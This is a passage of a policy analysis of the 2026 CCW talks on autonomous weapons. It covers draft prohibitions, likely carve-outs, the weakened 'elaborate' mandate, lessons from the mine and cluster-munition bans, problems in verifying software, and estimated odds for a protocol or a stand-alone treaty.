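Most of the agreed prohibitions cover weapons that are already illegal. The December draft bans the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with international humanitarian law. No government is likely to admit that it owns such a weapon, just as Britain at first denied that its M85 caused "unacceptable harm".

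Turkey went further and said that the agreed duties bind each state only to the extent of its own treaty obligations. Turkey has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that sets out many of the rules on attacks, so it might interpret the same clause more narrowly than France.

One prohibition, on weapons whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit, could still make some difference. The Red Cross reads it together with a requirement in the July draft that a weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A weapon that kept learning during a mission might fail that test. Turkey had asked for "adequately" before "predictable", which would make the test easier to pass.

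Each government would apply the test to its own weapons. Under the December draft, states carry out their own legal reviews and share information about them only voluntarily, subject to commercial secrecy. That is a weak check, as the makers' figures for the M85 showed. The July draft also required tests in realistic and varied conditions, which would help if governments did them honestly.

### Research, industry and source code

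On 4 September, Turkey gave the most detailed defence of producers' commercial interests, seeking to protect research, industry and source code. Other governments shared part of the concern. India argued that the definition refers to technological components as well as weapons, and that most of these components have more civilian uses than military ones. It wanted a new paragraph to protect peaceful research. The African members of the CCW, who support negotiations, also said the measures should not constrain the lawful development and purchase of technology for defence.

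According to an older chair's summary, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, states should not hamper civilian or military research in this field.

The protocol on blinding lasers, which still allowed useful lasers and did not ban production, is a closer precedent for autonomous weapons than the humanitarian bans. Those bans were much stricter on producers, and Italy's law covered even mine patents, but mines have no civilian use. Software that recognises a lorry in a video can serve a farm, a car maker or an army.

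### Four weapons under the September elements

The table applies in den Bosch's interpretation to four weapons. It assumes that the final text has no condition on timing.

| Weapon | Covered? | Likely result | With the Red Cross's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Yes | Lawful, with limits on use | Lawful |
| Munition that loiters in search of radars | Yes | Lawful, with limits on use | Lawful against military radars |
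| Drone that finishes an attack on one chosen tank | No | Only existing law applies | No change |
| Drone that hunts people in an area | Yes | Lawful if its owner can show that it complies with existing law | Banned |

Sailors who switch a gun like Phalanx to automatic set the criteria for a threat, and the gun then picks out each missile. The elements cover the gun because the sailors have chosen a category of target, not a specific one. China's wording would have left it out because the gun was designed to destroy missiles. The gun should easily meet the proposed limits, since it fires at nearby threats for a short time and the crew can switch it off. A later exclusion for defensive systems would exempt it even from those limits.

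Loitering munitions such as Israel's Harpy come close to Pakistan's description. They also choose targets within a category, but over a larger area and for longer, so limits on duration and area would affect them more. The Red Cross lists military radars as military objectives by nature, so its proposals would let Israel go on making the Harpy. If a commander sent one against a single known radar, the elements might not cover it at all. Brazil's condition on time and circumstances was meant to close that gap.

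The elements exclude a Ukrainian drone whose pilot selects a tank before jamming cuts the link, which suits Ukraine. The drone could be covered if it lost that tank and chose another. Coverage depends on what the weapon can do, but the exclusion depends on what people decided in a particular attack, so the same drone could be covered on one flight and excluded on the next. That would make it hard to write a ban on making or exporting such drones, because a manufacturer cannot know how a buyer will use each one.

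Campaigners most want to stop the drone that hunts people. Under the elements, its owner could keep it by maintaining that it can tell soldiers from civilians and recognise surrender. The Red Cross's ban would generally outlaw it, but might not if an operator sent it to find and kill one named person. That person could count as a specific target, as Norway's vehicle with the known number plate would, and the drone would then fall outside the definition on which the ban depends.

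### Which carve-outs are most likely

The ranking below runs from the most likely carve-out to the least likely. It assumes that CCW members go on deciding by consensus.

1. Attacks on a target that a person chose. This exclusion is nearly certain to survive. It is already in the agreed elements, and most of its critics wanted to narrow it, not delete it. Fire-by-command mines stayed legal on similar grounds.
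2. Research, civilian components and source code. These are almost as safe, because some supporters of a treaty want to protect them as well. The laser protocol shows how readily governments protect a technology with other uses.
3. Weapons that their owners judge to be lawful. A ban that each state applies to itself asks little of producers. Stricter tests for cluster munitions came from talks in which owners could not block the text.
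4. Production and stockpiling. The major powers accepted a laser ban that did not cover production, and software would be even harder to verify than lasers. A ban on transfer has a better chance, since the laser protocol contains one and several governments regret losing the clause.
5. Missile defences. Negotiators will probably spare them by name or write rules that they already meet. Germany and France kept their anti-tank shells by arguing that these did not cause the harm at issue, and the owners of defensive guns can make a similar case.
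6. Weapons that hunt people. This carve-out is likely but less secure, because it protects the weapon that causes most concern. Other governments refused an American exception for mines in Korea and a British one for the M85, but neither the United States nor Britain had a veto in those talks.
7. Attacks on objects that are military only because of their use. The limit that would prevent these attacks was in earlier drafts, and it would cost the makers of anti-radar munitions and ships' guns very little. It could return as a recommendation.
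8. Weapons that destroy objects without killing anyone. The companion clause to "lethal" already covers them, and many governments resisted even the phrase "with lethal force".
9. Weapons designed for some other purpose. Producers have already asked for this carve-out and failed to get it. They could reopen the question, but they would have to persuade governments that have watched makers rename blinding lasers as dazzlers.

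## A treaty with the main producers or without them

That ranking of carve-outs assumes that CCW members write the rules by consensus. At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they agreed to try to do so, but dropped wording that would have committed them to a treaty. Governments that want a treaty can spend two more years in the CCW or negotiate elsewhere without the main producers, as governments did for mines and cluster munitions.

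### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the mandate, had published a draft on 23 October. Løvold reports that it set aside fifteen days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028 and asked for a draft protocol by 2028, a year later than Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the conference week, and a dozen states wanted the faster timetable.

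Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the Monday, and delegates later bargained over the mandate in private. By Thursday evening they had put every operative part of the plan in square brackets, which mark wording that has not been agreed. The table is based on Løvold's account of what happened next.

| When | What the draft mandate proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
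| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument that would presumably be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
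| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account comes from hallway conversations. He reports, for example, that the head of Russia's delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. But the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed the main point when he told reporters that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and finally accepted "elaborate", according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026).

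The Group of Governmental Experts has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. States will decide only when the drafting ends whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Thöni said the talks would have to settle which weapons states can prohibit under international humanitarian law and which they can only regulate, so he still expects the group to discuss prohibitions, although the word is no longer in its mandate.

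### Progress or failure

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen as falling short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" in a press release that appears in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Tired negotiators said it was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

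The wording of the expert group's task gives the optimists some support. Its previous task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as Stop Killer Robots (2026) quotes it, and its new task is to produce the instrument itself. The word "elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty. In 2019 Russia persuaded the General Assembly to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted a binding treaty five years later.

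CCW members have also turned a vague mandate into binding law before. In 2002 they told an expert group to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war (unexploded and abandoned munitions) without specifying whether it would be legally binding. A year later they adopted a binding protocol, which the United States, Russia, China and India have all joined.

Critics focus on what the majority lost between Monday and Saturday. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the outcome lacked the urgent steps that such fast-moving technology required. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty talks, and he leaves office at the end of the year.

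The critics have the stronger argument, though losing "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" probably matters more than losing "negotiate", because supporters of a treaty must now get consensus to restore those terms. Russia and the United States can object to the text at every session and then to its legal status at the end. The 2003 protocol is also less encouraging than it looks, because it banned no weapon and qualified many of its duties with phrases such as "where feasible".

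Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". The majority accepted one anyway. About 50 governments blocked a weak CCW text on cluster munitions in 2011, but they already had a stronger treaty to protect. In 2026 there was no such treaty on autonomous weapons, and in October 163 states had voted to ask only for negotiations inside the CCW.

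### What the bans did to producers outside them

A stand-alone treaty on autonomous weapons would almost certainly start without the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Its supporters say it would influence them anyway, citing the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which changed the conduct of states that never joined, though mostly in trade.

Landmine Monitor has listed nine countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty that formally stopped exporting some or all anti-personnel mines, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea. Known sales between governments almost ceased. The treaty was not the only cause, since the American moratorium dates from 1992 and the Israeli one from 1994, both before it was adopted. The Russian and Chinese moratoriums covered only certain types of mine.

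Singapore announced an indefinite moratorium on exporting cluster munitions in November 2008, a week before other governments signed the treaty banning them. In 2015 its main manufacturer, ST Engineering, said it no longer designed, made or sold them. The company also renounced anti-personnel mines, which had led Norway's state pension fund to exclude it in 2002. The government has never promised that Singapore won't make either weapon again, so campaigners still count the country as a producer.

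Textron's exit is the clearest case of a treaty affecting a company in a country that refused to join it. American forces had bought no new cluster munitions since 2007, so Textron relied on foreign customers for its sensor-fuzed bomb. One of them, Saudi Arabia, used the bombs in Yemen, where campaigners documented bomblets that had failed to explode. In May 2016 the Obama administration held up further deliveries. That August Textron announced that it would stop making the bomb, citing weak orders and the political difficulty of getting sales approved. Neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia had joined the treaty. Textron still lost its market because of the stigma, but only because American forces had already stopped buying.

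Investors added to the pressure. At least eleven members of the cluster munition treaty have passed laws against investing in companies that make the weapon. Such pressure helped persuade Hanwha to sell its cluster munitions business, though the sale alone did not close the production line.

The fall in the number of producing states is weaker evidence than it first appears, because most states that stopped making cluster munitions or mines also joined the treaty banning them. Argentina is the only state that has stopped making cluster munitions without joining the treaty. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped making mines without joining the mine ban. The bans therefore reduced production mainly by recruiting producers, and had much less effect on those that did not join.

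Even the effects on trade weakened once a large war created demand. The United States set aside its own export limits to supply Ukraine, and its new order for cluster munitions went to a state-owned manufacturer, which has no private shareholders for campaigners to lobby. South Korea appears to be producing again too. For about fifteen years after 2008, states outside the treaty mostly refrained from selling a weapon that few armies urgently wanted. Their restraint kept the weapons out of some wars, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat a weapon in heavy demand.

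### Which effects would carry over

Investors would have less leverage over the makers of autonomous weapons. Hanwha could drop cluster munitions because it had much larger businesses to protect. Baykar's core business is armed drones. Its founding family owns it, and the Turkish state owns STM, so a Norwegian pension fund can put little pressure on either company.

Customers would have more influence, at least in Europe. If Norway, Austria and Germany joined a strict treaty, a Turkish or Israeli company could no longer sell them the banned drones. But it could sell them a version that waits for an operator's order and keep selling the banned one elsewhere. Textron had no such option, because it could not sell some customers a cluster bomb without submunitions.

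Stigma depends on being able to show which weapon did the harm. Cluster munitions leave recognisable remains, which is how Instalaza's were identified in Libya. A drone can leave the same wreckage whether it chose its own target or a pilot steered it, and the UN panel on Libya never established which had happened.

### Checking software

Neither humanitarian ban has a permanent inspectorate. Members report their stocks and factories and the destruction of both, and other governments and campaigners compare the reports with what they find on the ground. This works fairly well because people can count mines and close the factories that make them.

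Autonomous weapons are harder to count. A small attack drone carries a camera, a computer, a radio and a warhead, and software on the computer can recognise a vehicle and keep the drone pointed at it. In one version, the pilot selects the vehicle, and the drone finishes the attack if jamming cuts the link. In another, the drone attacks anything its software classes as an enemy vehicle with enough confidence, without a person's approval. The two versions can use identical parts and may differ only in one setting, which a manufacturer could change across a whole fleet with an update and change back before an inspection.

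This undermines the strongest safeguard in the earlier bans, the destruction of stocks. Finland must wait years for new mines because it destroyed its old ones. A state that left a treaty on autonomous weapons could restore the banned function on the day its obligations ended, because it would have been allowed to keep its drones without that function.

The September elements worsen the problem because they define an autonomous weapon by what it "is capable of". If that includes what a drone could do after an update, the definition covers almost any drone with a camera and a good processor. If it includes only what the drone can do with the software installed today, an update can move it in or out of the definition overnight. Negotiators will have to choose between these readings before anyone can check compliance.

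Civilian companies and researchers write much of the software that recognises people and vehicles, and some publish it for anyone to download. Workers at Valsella could stop two mine designs from going abroad because the company held the patents and the production know-how. Nobody can do that with a published program. A treaty could still cover the company that connects such a program to a warhead, and members could prosecute companies on their own territory, but states outside the treaty would lose little.

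Governments could check some rules on autonomous weapons by requiring each weapon to record who approved each attack and when, and requiring armies to keep the records for investigators. They could also limit how long a weapon may search and over what area, which is easier to observe than its code. Enemies will sometimes capture a drone and read its memory, though few people would trust one belligerent's account of another's software. These methods are better at showing how an army used a weapon than whether it owns one, which suggests that rules on use would be easier to enforce than a ban on production or stockpiling.

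A treaty can be useful without inspection. The cluster munition treaty has no inspectors, and campaigners have confirmed no case of a member using or making the weapons after joining. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors either. But most members of the cluster munition treaty had little wish to cheat, and no army badly wanted the lasers. Armies do want self-guided drones, so they would have a stronger motive to cheat, and they would also have a better chance of hiding it.

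### Three possible outcomes

The CCW talks could end with a non-binding text or with a protocol that mostly restates existing law. Governments could also leave the talks and write a stand-alone treaty. The table gives estimates of which producers would accept each outcome, based on their stated positions and on how comparable states responded to the earlier bans.

| Producer | Non-binding text | Protocol restating existing law | Stand-alone treaty |
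|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Possibly, under a later president | No |
| Russia | Probably | Unlikely | No |
| Israel, Turkey | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| China, India, South Korea | Yes | Probably | No |
| Ukraine | Yes | Probably | Not while at war |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes, if India joins | Unlikely without India |
| Britain, France, Germany | Yes | Yes | Only with carve-outs and protection for joint operations |
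| Brazil | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, given its objections to leaving the CCW |
| Austria | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By the end of 2028, the most likely result seems to be a non-binding text or no agreement (roughly a 70% chance). The United States and Russia have both said they would prefer voluntary guidelines, and either can refuse anything stronger. Early signs of a non-binding text would include drafts that use "should" where treaties use "shall", and American proposals to exchange information about national practice instead of setting rules. Such a text would constrain producers very little, since they could drop it as easily as the United States dropped its 1% limit on duds.

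A protocol that mostly repeats existing law has perhaps a 20% chance of being adopted. Russia argues that existing law is enough, so such a protocol would restrict little that Russia claims a right to do, but Russia has objected to binding rules as such. Members may also allow a protocol to be adopted and then not join it, since each state chooses which CCW protocols to accept. The protocol could not bind Iran or North Korea, which are not in the CCW.

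The best sign that a protocol is coming would be producers bargaining hard over its details, as Britain did in Dublin when it was deciding to sign. Governments have less reason to do so if they expect the text to be voluntary. If China, India or the United States start asking for named exemptions for missile defences and guided missiles, they probably think the rules will bind them.

The timing makes a protocol less likely. CCW members usually hold their annual meeting in November, so they would settle the instrument's legal form within weeks of the 2028 American presidential election, while the Trump administration is still in office. Since American policy on mines has changed with almost every president, supporters of a protocol might do better to extend the talks into 2029 than to accept a voluntary text.

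There is about a one in ten chance of a stand-alone treaty by the end of 2028, and a better chance after that. When the CCW failed to ban landmines, Canada gathered willing states within five months, and Norway did the same for cluster munitions within three. If no government has issued a similar invitation by about April 2027, the majority has probably decided to let the CCW's two years run out. A stand-alone process would then be more likely to start after a CCW failure in November 2028.

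Austria is the obvious host for treaty talks outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), because it gathered more than 140 governments in Vienna in 2024 to discuss autonomous weapons. Belgium warned in October that failing to agree a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. If Belgium acted on that warning by backing outside talks, it would be a stronger sign of a move away from the CCW than an Austrian invitation, because Belgium is in NATO and Austria is not. Another sign would be a General Assembly resolution that sets up negotiations under the Assembly's rules, which allow a vote. The Assembly did this for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

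The value of such a treaty would depend heavily on whether Britain, France and Germany joined. The Convention on Cluster Munitions mattered because about half of the weapon's producers joined it. A treaty that only Austria and a few smaller producers joined would cover hardly any autonomous weapons. Britain, France and Germany would probably want to keep weapons such as Brimstone and to go on fighting beside American forces that use autonomous weapons routinely. A treaty that allowed both could still ban drones that hunt people. The CCW is unlikely to ban them while Russia and the United States have a veto. The ban might close the European market to such drones, but it would probably do little to stop Russia or Ukraine from using them in the present war.
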